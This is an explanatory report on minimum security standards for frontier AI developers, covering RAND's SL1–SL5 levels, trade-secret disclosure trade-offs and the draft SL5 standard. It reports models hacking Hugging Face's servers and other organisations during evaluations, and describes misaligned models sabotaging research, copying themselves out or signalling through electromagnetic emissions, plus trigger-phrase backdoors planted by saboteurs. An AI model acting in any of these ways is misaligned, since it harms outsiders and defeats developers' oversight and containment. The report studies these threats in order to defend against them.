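# Minimum cybersecurity standards for AI developers and the protection of trade secrets

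## What would a minimum security standard cover, and where does it meet trade secrets?

A minimum cybersecurity standard for AI developers is a set of security requirements that every covered firm must meet. The covered firms are frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Governments, researchers and some of the firms themselves have proposed such standards, mainly to stop outsiders or disloyal employees from stealing or sabotaging the models. A standard does little unless somebody can check that a firm meets it, which requires examining how the firm guards its systems. The checker would see some information that the firm keeps from competitors, attackers or both.

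### What there is to protect

Most proposals start from the model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), gives two reasons for putting weights first. First, training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the weights, a thief would need only the hardware and the model's architecture, its basic layout, which a thief may be able to work out from the weights. Second, weights are comparatively easy to guard, because they run to terabytes and few jobs require anyone to read or copy the whole file.

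Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for designing and training models, are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods are in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and that some of the most valuable are short enough to learn from an overheard phone call. They are worth stealing because they save computing power. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method doesn't give the thief a working model right away, but they can apply it to every later model if they have the chips, data and engineers to do so, or sell it to someone who does.

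Training data matter too, though RAND considers developers to have less exclusive control over them because the data often come from public sources or commercial suppliers. A thief would mostly gain the developer's work in selecting and cleaning them.

The remaining asset is the integrity of the training process. An attacker who can alter the training data or code could degrade a model, or plant a behaviour that appears only when a user types a particular phrase. The developer would then distribute the sabotaged model to its customers. A minimum standard would need to cover both theft and sabotage, but the two RAND studies, which contain the best-developed thinking about security for AI developers, concentrate on theft and largely set integrity aside.

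These security measures are distinct from safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) treats the two as separate standards. The deployment standard concerns users who try to talk the model into helping with, say, a biological weapon, and Anthropic's defences include software that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The security standard concerns people who try to steal the weights. A model that refuses every dangerous request can still be stored on a poorly secured server. Misuse safeguards depend on security more than the reverse, because a thief who runs the weights on their own machines avoids the screening altogether.

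### Controls, standards and checks

The US standards agency NIST publishes SP 800-53, a general catalogue of about 1,000 security controls (specific safeguards) in 20 families. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) noted that no equivalent existed for AI and asked NIST or an industry body to write one.

A security standard can be prescriptive, specifying which controls a firm must have and how they must work, or outcome-based, specifying what the firm must prevent and leaving the method to the firm. Anthropic's security standard, which the company wrote for itself, is closer to outcome-based, because it requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include criminal hackers, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not state programmes that single out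 the company. Anthropic chose and added more than 100 new controls to meet the standard. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are similarly defined by the strongest attacker each should stop.

An outcome-based standard gives a firm more freedom than one that prescribes specific measures, but it probably also requires the firm to reveal more to its assessor. For example, if a rule requires a particular lock, the assessor only has to inspect the lock. To judge whether a building would keep out burglars of a given skill, the assessor has to examine the doors, the windows, the alarm and the habits of the people inside.

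Under self-attestation, the firm signs a statement that it meets the standard. No outsider checks the claim, so the firm discloses no secrets. In a third-party audit, an outside assessor checks compliance. The assessor's opinion carries more weight than the firm's own, but only because someone outside the firm has seen its internal workings.

### What makes something a trade secret

An AI developer's trade secrets can include much more than the obvious ones, its weights and algorithmic secrets. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) reduces the legal tests to two conditions. The information must be secret, meaning that the public does not know it and the firm takes steps to protect it, such as security measures and confidentiality agreements. It must also be commercially valuable because it is secret. Almost any kind of information can meet these conditions.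 Hattingh's list for AI firms includes system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the amount of computing power used, research ideas, and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability may be a trade secret.

The first condition ties trade secrets to security. A firm that leaves its methods lying about may lose its legal claim to them, so a minimum standard pushes developers towards something the law already expects of anyone who wants protection. The earliest US commitments made the link explicit. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to run insider-threat programmes for unreleased weights that matched the protection of their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". (This is a relative yardstick. A firm that guards its other secrets badly could meet it by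 guarding its weights just as badly.)

To prove its security to a sceptical reader, a firm would need a plan detailed enough to describe where the weights are, who can reach them and what would happen if someone tried to take them. That description may itself satisfy both of Hattingh's conditions, and it would be useful to a thief either way. RAND's researchers accept that developers hold security information which they cannot "responsibly communicate externally". But they also think policymakers need a shared understanding of how a firm's measures translate into actual security, because one security team's mistaken view could have consequences far beyond the firm.

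### Requirement, plan, evidence, verdict

Deciding what should be public is easier if security information is split into four kinds. A security regime can disclose the requirement (the rule itself), the plan (how a given firm meets it), the evidence (proof that the firm does what it planned) and the verdict (pass or fail). Each can go to a different audience.

The table gives one plausible division for a rule that two people must approve any export of model weights, though a legislature could draw the lines elsewhere. An export is any copy that leaves the secure systems where the firm keeps the weights.

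| | In the example | Who might see it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "Two people must approve any export of weights" | Everyone | Almost nothing about any one firm |
| Plan | The approval system, who may approve, the exceptions | Regulator and auditor in full; public and customers in summary | Weak points; the layout of the firm's computing |
| Evidence | Logs of requests and approvals, test results | Auditor; regulator on request | Names, file sizes, destinations, product plans |
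| Verdict | Pass or fail, with a date | Everyone, or regulator and customers first | Little if a pass; an opening if a fail |

The requirement is harmless to publish, because a rival learns nothing about a particular firm from it and an attacker learns only that one stolen password will not be enough. Anthropic recommended a broader version to the whole industry in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), comparing it to a vault that needs two people with two keys. But requirements are not always public. Defense One (2026) reported that the US executive order of June 2026 on AI and security called for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the administration then reportedly finished its voluntary framework for the developers of those models in August and declined to release it. Without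 the text, outsiders cannot judge whether a developer meets the framework.

The plan can be described in more or less detail. Anthropic has published a summary of its version of the control. An employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission then expires automatically. Publishing that much is probably safe, and many firms could copy it. A full plan would add which software enforces the rule, which staff can approve requests, what happens if the system fails overnight, and which machines the rule does not yet cover. An attacker would most want the list of uncovered machines. Such gaps exist in practice, and Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still has to do.

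Evidence of compliance contains many commercial secrets. For example, one line of an approval log might record that a named engineer asked to copy a two-terabyte file to a named cloud company's data centre, gave the reason as "customer trial, new coding model", and got a second engineer's approval eleven seconds later. An attacker who saw this line would learn which two people to bribe or deceive, which route to watch, and that the second engineer may approve requests without reading them. A competitor would learn about a planned product and a business partner, and could estimate the model's size, because at two bytes per weight a two-terabyte file holds about a trillion weights.

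An auditor who only wants to know whether two different people approved each export needs hardly any of this. The firm could replace the names with codes and redact the size, destination and reason, and the log would still show two approvals before each recorded export. But an engineer who found a way around the approval system would leave no entry. To rule that out, the auditor has to compare the log with something else, such as records of network traffic or the settings of the storage system, which may require a good deal of secret information.

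Publishing only whether a developer passed a security assessment reveals the least about its security. Anthropic names several security certifications it holds, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, so anyone can know that it passed without seeing what the assessors saw. Publishing a fail is riskier because it shows attackers where to try until the firm has fixed the problem, so a regime might reasonably let the regulator withhold it for a while. A single overall result also reveals less than a result for each control, but it is less useful to a customer who cares about a particular control. Anyone who sees only the verdict must also rely on the assessor's judgment.

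### Two reasons for keeping quiet

In the log entry above, the file size is a commercial secret, the engineers' names are a security matter, and the destination is both. Commercial secrecy and security are different grounds for withholding information, though companies and officials often group them as "sensitive information". The state transparency bills that Hattingh reviewed in 2025 listed them separately, allowing developers to redact details to protect trade secrets or to protect public safety, national security or cybersecurity.

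Commercial secrecy protects a firm's advantage over rivals, while secrecy to hinder attackers protects anyone an attack would harm, which may include people with no connection to the firm. When Anthropic described its misuse safeguards, it did not say which weapons scenarios it had prioritized, because it did not want to encourage attempts. That list would probably have been of little use to a competitor. Hattingh argues that the law should treat the two grounds for secrecy differently, so that a developer's commercial interest gives way when the public needs information to understand a catastrophic risk, but a redaction stands if the developer can justify it on safety or security grounds.

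In practice the distinction is less clear. Some attackers are rivals, and Anthropic lists corporate espionage teams among those it wants to keep out. Firms also have a reason to apply too broadly whichever label is harder to challenge. Hattingh worries mainly about trade secrets, where a firm with only an arguable claim will tend to redact first, because courts often rule on the claim only if somebody sues. A security label could be used the same way, and an outsider who cannot see the redacted text would struggle to challenge either.

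### How the question arose

The idea of binding security rules for AI developers is only a few years old. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy included cyber, physical and personnel security requirements for frontier models in a list that Lizka (2023) reposted as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*. A few weeks later, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of 51 respondents, 88% agreed that leading developers should have military-grade information security and 78% that they should comply with security standards. Of the 38 who answered a question on dual control, the two-person idea, 84% were in favour. The researchers had picked experts in AI safety and governance, so the figures do not show what the wider industry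 thought. On July 21, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first round of White House commitments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation on the same matters replaced them, and within days Anthropic was suggesting that governments might in time mandate such measures through purchasing rules or regulation. Federal policy has not moved steadily toward mandates. President Trump revoked a mandatory Biden-era review requirement in January 2025, and the June 2026 order brought back a voluntary version, under which companies can submit models up to 30 days before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). In September 2026 six companies signed a further voluntary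 accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Binding rules have come from outside the federal government, chiefly from California and the European Union.

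## Why might developers not protect their models well enough on their own?

Frontier developers already have strong reasons to protect their models from theft. A government that imposes a minimum standard assumes that the protection developers would choose on their own is still less than everyone else needs.

### The case for leaving it to the firms

Weights and methods are a developer's most valuable property. According to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. Much of that value depends on rivals not having the same models, so these firms have a strong reason to protect them even without a legal requirement. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that many leading developers have the money and expertise to secure their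 systems without government help, and that several have published commitments to strengthen their safeguards as their models improve.

The necessary practices are also mostly familiar. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The testimony recommends building on established controls, such as access restrictions and continuous monitoring, and takes no position on specific policies. The familiarity of these practices also supports the case for mandatory standards, since a regulator could require them without having to invent new ones.

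Strict mandatory rules could slow the leading firms, keep small ones out of the market, and give an advantage to competitors in countries such as China that may not face similar rules. Rules also become outdated. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plant operators considered it irrelevant by then. The benefits of a mandate are harder to show. The same researchers compared security regimes in industries from nuclear power to payment cards, but could not say which produced the best security because the covered firms publish so little about their performance.

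Governments could help developers without imposing requirements on them. A May 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that US agencies speed up technical standards for high-security data centres, test advanced security measures with industry and extend voluntary partnerships for detecting threats, according to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*. This help seems most useful against foreign intelligence services, because a firm may be willing to defend itself against them but unable to, and ordering it to try harder would do little.

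### Harm to others, and the race

The main reason is that the developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. It still has its own copy of the model, and its loss is mostly commercial. If the thief uses the stolen copy for cyberattacks or to help make a biological weapon, the victims may be people who have never dealt with the developer. A company has too little reason to pay to prevent a security failure that would hurt others more than itself. Mitch and colleagues found the same reasoning behind the US rules for chemical plants, where more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of the sites.

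Competition weakens the incentive to invest in security. Security takes money and staff time and can slow research, so a firm that spends less on it than its peers may release its next model sooner. Mitch and colleagues argue that developers may hold back on security if they believe their rivals are doing so, and they cite former employees who described a lax approach at leading firms that did not want to slow down. A shared rule reduces the problem because a firm that complies does not fall behind rivals who must also comply. It would still fall behind firms the rule doesn't cover, so the objection about foreign competitors remains.

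Electricity is another precedent. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry adopted voluntary reliability standards, but some companies did not fully follow them. In 2005, two years after an even larger blackout, Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise violators. AI developers don't share a grid, but a thief who wants a powerful model can attack whichever of several developers is least guarded.

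The comparison is imperfect because the power industry had already experienced decades of blackouts. Mitch and colleagues concede that little precedent shows how security lapses at AI firms could greatly harm society. The disagreement over a mandate is therefore largely about how dangerous the models are or will soon be. People who expect catastrophic misuse will find nuclear power the right comparison, but others may reasonably prefer voluntary measures.

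### A worked example

The Gordon–Loeb model, which the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, can show how far a firm's interest might differ from everyone's. In the model, security spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer.

Suppose the chance of a breach is

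p(z) = 0.2 / (0.01z + 1)

where z is security spending in millions of dollars. With no spending the chance is 20%. Spending $100 million halves it to 10%, but halving it again takes another $200 million.

A firm that would lose $1 billion in a breach wants to minimise the sum of its spending, z, and its expected loss, 1,000 × p(z), both in millions of dollars. It should keep spending until another $1 million would reduce its expected loss by only $1 million. That happens when (0.01z + 1)² = 2, so the firm spends about $41 million and still has a 14% risk of a breach.

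Now suppose the breach would do $10 billion of harm, $9 billion of it to other people. Replacing 1,000 with 10,000 gives (0.01z + 1)² = 20. The best spending is now about $347 million, and the remaining risk is 4.5%. The extra $306 million would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $97 million, so the firm has no commercial reason to spend it, even though it would reduce everyone else's expected loss by about $870 million.

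Racing other developers makes security more expensive for the firm, because security work delays its products. If each dollar spent on security also costs it a dollar in delays, the firm in this example spends nothing on security.

| What the firm takes into account | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Security spending plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own $1 billion loss | $41 million | 14% | $1.46 billion |
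| All $10 billion of harm | $347 million | 4.5% | $0.79 billion |
| Its own $1 billion loss, with a dollar of delay for each dollar of security | Nothing | 20% | $2 billion |

In this formula, whenever the total harm is ten times the firm's own loss, the firm leaves the risk about three times as high as it should be, as long as its own loss is at least $500 million. Below that amount the formula has the firm spend nothing, which is unrealistic, since real firms with less to lose do buy some security. An opponent of mandates could object that $1 billion is far too low a loss to assume for a company worth hundreds of billions, and that a firm with $10 billion to lose would spend $347 million without being told to. But the total harm might be larger as well, so the firm could still leave the risk too high.

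The model leaves out a good deal:

- Attackers adapt. They try harder as models become more valuable, and when one firm improves its defences they may move on to a weaker one. Firms that each want to avoid being the easiest target could even spend too much.
- Attackers differ in skill. A single smooth curve covers both a criminal gang and a state intelligence service, although $300 million might stop nearly all gangs and hardly trouble the best state programmes.
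- Nobody knows the size of the harm to others, and the case for a mandate depends heavily on it.
- A mandate has costs of its own. The model assumes that firms spend the money well, whereas a poor rule could make them spend it on paperwork.

The example gives a reason why even a competent, well-informed firm might protect its models too little, but a legislature can't use it to decide how much security to require.

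### What has happened so far

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. They reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, but the two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing. Anthropic also says it has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

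If Anthropic's account is right, an intruder in its office software could not reach its model weights, which is some evidence that a developer can protect its most valuable asset with controls it chooses itself. The incident is less reassuring about algorithmic secrets, because researchers discuss them in meetings and chat messages. A standard that covered only the weights would not have addressed the intrusion. Companies outside AI share the weakness. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone.

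Outsiders also gained access through a supplier to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations for defensive work. Tech Brew (2026) reports that members of a group on the chat platform Discord told Bloomberg they got in on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the programme. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group could use the model, but neither outlet reports that the group copied the weights, and Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The case supports extending a standard to contractors who can access a restricted model.

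*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes earlier lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview, and later that month the source code of its Claude Code application. The essay rates the leading companies at roughly RAND's SL3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states, and describes "powerful incentives in favor of little to no action beyond the status quo". It offers no audit results to support this rating, but mistakes like Anthropic's suggest ordinary carelessness persists even at a firm that takes security seriously.

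In one of two criminal cases involving insiders, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in a conference room on September 30, 2026, and the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the engineer is charged with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, and the criminal complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings. Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026) adds that the device's contents were encrypted. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

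In the other case, the Justice Department announced in March 2024 that a grand jury had indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to the indictment, Ding copied trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. The secrets concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, not model weights. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026.

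These cases show that firms need protection from their own staff, but they are fairly weak support for a mandate, because developers already have a strong commercial reason to prevent the theft of secrets that would help a rival. OpenAI found the recorder on its own, called the FBI and put a camera in the room. The cases are more useful for deciding what a standard should contain. Limits on copying files to outside accounts might have stopped Ding, but they would not prevent someone from planting a microphone.

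The events behind California's suit against OpenAI harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation, PBS reported. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The damage did not require anyone to steal a model, so a standard aimed only at theft would miss much of the problem. Some controls would help with both, such as a strict limit on outgoing connections, which hinders both a thief copying weights and an AI agent trying to leave its test environment.

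Liability suits like this one could also be an alternative to mandates. If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, the firm in the worked example would count the full $10 billion and choose to spend $347 million. The firm would choose its own controls, and no regulator would have to inspect anything in advance. But a hospital that lost its records to a hacker might never learn that the hacker had used a stolen model, let alone whose. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer is worth, and bankruptcy would limit what the victims could recover. Liability therefore seems to work better for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the source is known, than for the theft of weights.

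No one confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights in any of these incidents. The controls developers chose for themselves may have worked so far, or the most capable thieves may have avoided detection. There isn't enough public information to tell which.

### Who should the standard cover?

The harm a thief could do depends more on the model than on the size of the company that made it. A small firm with a dangerous model may have the weakest incentive to protect it, because the firm has less of its own to lose. It would also find compliance hardest to afford. Mitch and colleagues recommend requirements that fit both a firm's risk and its capacity, but these criteria conflict when a firm's risk justifies strict rules that it lacks the capacity to meet. Governments could pay part of the cost instead of lowering the requirement. Most small AI companies build nothing near the frontier,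 and a threshold based on something like the computing power used in training could exempt them.

The standard should also apply to models before their release, and to those that are never released. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that these may be the most dangerous models a developer has. They can include versions without safeguards, which staff use in evaluations, and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave to study the results. A thief would not have to get around refusals to misuse these versions.

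Keeping weights secret makes no sense for open-weight developers, who publish theirs for anyone to download. Open models also weaken the argument for guarding closed ones. If a freely available model can do most of what a stolen one could, the theft adds little harm, so an anti-theft standard mainly protects closed models' lead over open ones. Meserole describes another way to close that lead, adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. This transfers capabilities without the safeguards, and if the developer publishes the copy, anyone can misuse it. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the copier only needs to use the model.

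There are still reasons to cover open-weight developers. Until they publish a model's weights, they need to keep them secure so that they can test the model and decide whether to release it. They may also have internal versions that they never intend to publish. A standard could forbid unauthorised copying and leave the decision to publish to other rules. Requiring every covered developer to keep its weights secret permanently would effectively ban open release.

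Sabotage is at least as serious a threat to an open model as to a closed one. If an attacker planted a hidden behaviour during training, it would reach everyone who downloaded the model, and the developer could not recall the copies. Outsiders can examine published weights, but they would struggle to find a behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. A standard for developers of open models should therefore restrict who can change the training data and code, and require developers to record each change and sign the released file so that users can check that their copy is genuine. The records could be commercially sensitive, because a developer that gives away its weights may still keep its data and training methods secret.

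## What do the security levels written for AI developers demand?

Many AI security proposals use the five levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights. General frameworks such as NIST's have increasingly let each organisation define its own security requirements. RAND thought this approach suited AI developers poorly, because two firms could both believe their security was robust while preparing for very different attackers. It therefore tied each level to a class of attacker and listed measures that should stop that class.

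### From attackers to levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and government specialists. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill, staff, time and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these classes in 2026. Each security level should stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones, and it includes every control from the levels below it.

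| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | What that attacker has | Some controls the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, physical security keys, outside security reviews |
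| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee's access | Copy-resistant access to weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most state operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of the public | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

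The controls are meant to counter 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. These range from guessing passwords and exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees, planting a job candidate and, at the extreme, a military takeover. Some cost little, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers included a vector if they found it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

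Experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for each class of attacker to use against an average technology company with basic security. RAND generally placed a measure against a vector in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, which is one reason SL4 differs so much from SL3. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, since most advanced state attacks never become public.

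A developer has to cover all these routes, because strong protection on one route does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent protection against hackers does not help if someone has left a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

### SL3 in practice

Proposals most often suggest SL3 as the minimum, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers has drawn on it. One reason is probably that SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 covers them, and a company can reach it without rebuilding its data centres.

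A researcher who wants to take the weights home from an SL3 developer will find them only on a few dedicated central machines. The researcher can use the model through software that answers queries or runs experiments but makes copying the weights difficult. More direct access requires other people's approval. Staff and automated tools watch for unusual behaviour, and employees know this. The firm also plants honeypots, which are decoy files or systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. If the researcher gets past all this, a second, independent layer of security should still stand in the way.

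Many of these measures also work against outside gangs, since a hacker who takes over an employee's account looks much like an insider. Other measures are mainly meant to stop outsiders. Guards sweep the premises for intruders and hidden devices. The firm limits how many queries one account can make, so that a customer cannot easily rebuild the model from its answers. Suppliers must be about as secure as the firm, and RAND extends this requirement to air-conditioning suppliers.

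The experts mostly agreed on SL3, though a few would have made it slightly stricter or looser. They disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better software for using the weights reduces the conflict because it lets researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

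Fully meeting RAND's SL3 list already requires a firm to reveal secrets to outsiders. The list includes a well-funded attack exercise by an elite external team with access to the firm's designs and code, though the firm can choose the team and bind it to confidentiality.

### Why the top levels need new hardware, buildings and staff vetting

Much of SL3 relies on software, and a leading intelligence agency may know of flaws in it that nobody else has found. At SL4, a developer can therefore no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points and has to build the most important limits into physical devices.

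A cap on outgoing data, for example, limits how fast a thief can remove a model's weights. If the model takes up two terabytes and each token of output takes four bytes, a research group that draws 10,000 tokens a second needs a channel of 40 kilobytes a second. If a device physically prevents anything faster, a thief who took over the entire channel would need about 19 months to remove the weights. A public service that produces a million tokens a second needs a channel of 4 megabytes a second, which would let the thief finish in less than six days.

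RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. In this example both groups could be right, because the cap protects a model used for internal research far better than one with millions of customers.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. RAND's experts strongly favoured it but judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for this use.

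Computers leak information through electromagnetic signals, power use and sound, which a state may be able to pick up from outside the building. Shielding and physical separation are much easier to include in a new building than to add to an old one. States can also bribe, threaten or plant employees, so staff vetting matters too. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests for staff, and the firm also vets its investors, who might use their influence to gain access.

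SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4, and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. RAND concluded in 2024 that products then on sale could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developing and installing what was missing might take about five years.

### The SL5 Standard

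RAND said its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level into a standard. In March 2026 it published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The draft is intended to give developers the option, by 2028 or 2029, of activating SL5 security within six months of deciding to.

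The draft is designed against RAND's strongest class of attacker, and its main intended user is a developer that has almost fully automated its AI research. It assumes that such a firm would gain more from using its models for research than from selling access to them. The draft can therefore forbid any connection between the protected network and the outside world, which avoids the problem RAND could not solve. But this leaves open how to protect an equally dangerous model that the firm is selling to the public.

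The draft covers model weights, research code, the data that goes into models and their outputs, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Each developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection. A government that adopted the draft as a minimum standard would probably want to set that threshold itself.

Version 0.1 contains only requirements that take years to prepare for. A chip maker has to include security features before it finalises a design, and a developer cannot quickly build a shielded building or vet hundreds of employees. Thiergart and colleagues leave most ordinary controls to later versions, which will build on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified data. A firm that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still fall short of SL5.

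The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, nearly all of them additions to NIST SP 800-53. NIST's controls contain blanks for each organisation to complete. The draft reprints NIST's text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for AI developers.

NIST's dual authorisation control, AC-3(2), requires two people to approve certain actions and lets the organisation choose which. The draft tells developers to concentrate on actions that involve protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. At least one of the two approvers must hold the highest of five staff clearances. Developers must enforce the rule technically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. NIST also suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. None of these measures would prevent the second approver from agreeing without reading the request.

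**Preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10).** NIST requires an organisation to prevent the unauthorised removal of information and to test whether it can do so. The draft adds a physical cap on data leaving each "Weight Enclave", the isolated network where a developer keeps and runs its protected models. The firm sets the cap low enough that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long, even if nobody noticed the theft. Larger legitimate transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it, and Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls otherwise. The cap could also make training across several sites impractical. They speculate that sites might exchange updates once a day on drives carried between buildings.

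NIST control CM-7(5), on authorised software, requires a system to block every program except those on an approved list. Inside a Weight Enclave, the draft allows only code that the firm has tested and cryptographically signed, and it bans interactive coding. Researchers can try new code quickly on the wider protected network, where they have no direct access to the weights.

The physical rules resemble those for rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors, only one of which can be open at a time. Cameras, microphones and wireless devices are not allowed, and two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

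### When the insider is a model

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat. A misaligned model, which pursues goals its developer did not intend, might sabotage research or try to copy itself to an outside computer. The draft has no controls specifically for this threat, because many of the defences against states would also help. For example, a cap on outgoing data slows both a spy and a model that is copying itself. The firm also runs experiments written by AI in confined environments with few privileges. Shielding has a second use, since an advanced model might be able to send signals by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

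Some insider controls, such as reference checks, restrictions on what employees do after leaving and the threat of prosecution, mean little for a model. Unlike a human insider, who has to obtain the weights, a model already runs inside the enclave that holds them. Model-written code might therefore need stricter review than an employee's code. The Hugging Face break-in has made the threat less speculative, although the models in that case attacked another company's servers rather than stealing their own weights.

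Thiergart (2025) argued in a May talk, *Security*, that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find something better. On this view, a standard that promised permanent containment would be misleading.

### Proposals for a national push

Private companies may be unable to meet some of SL5's requirements. The draft requires employees to complete a private version of the US government's background form, and the two highest clearances also require interviews. But a company can check the answers only against sources it can legally use, and some US states restrict how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough.

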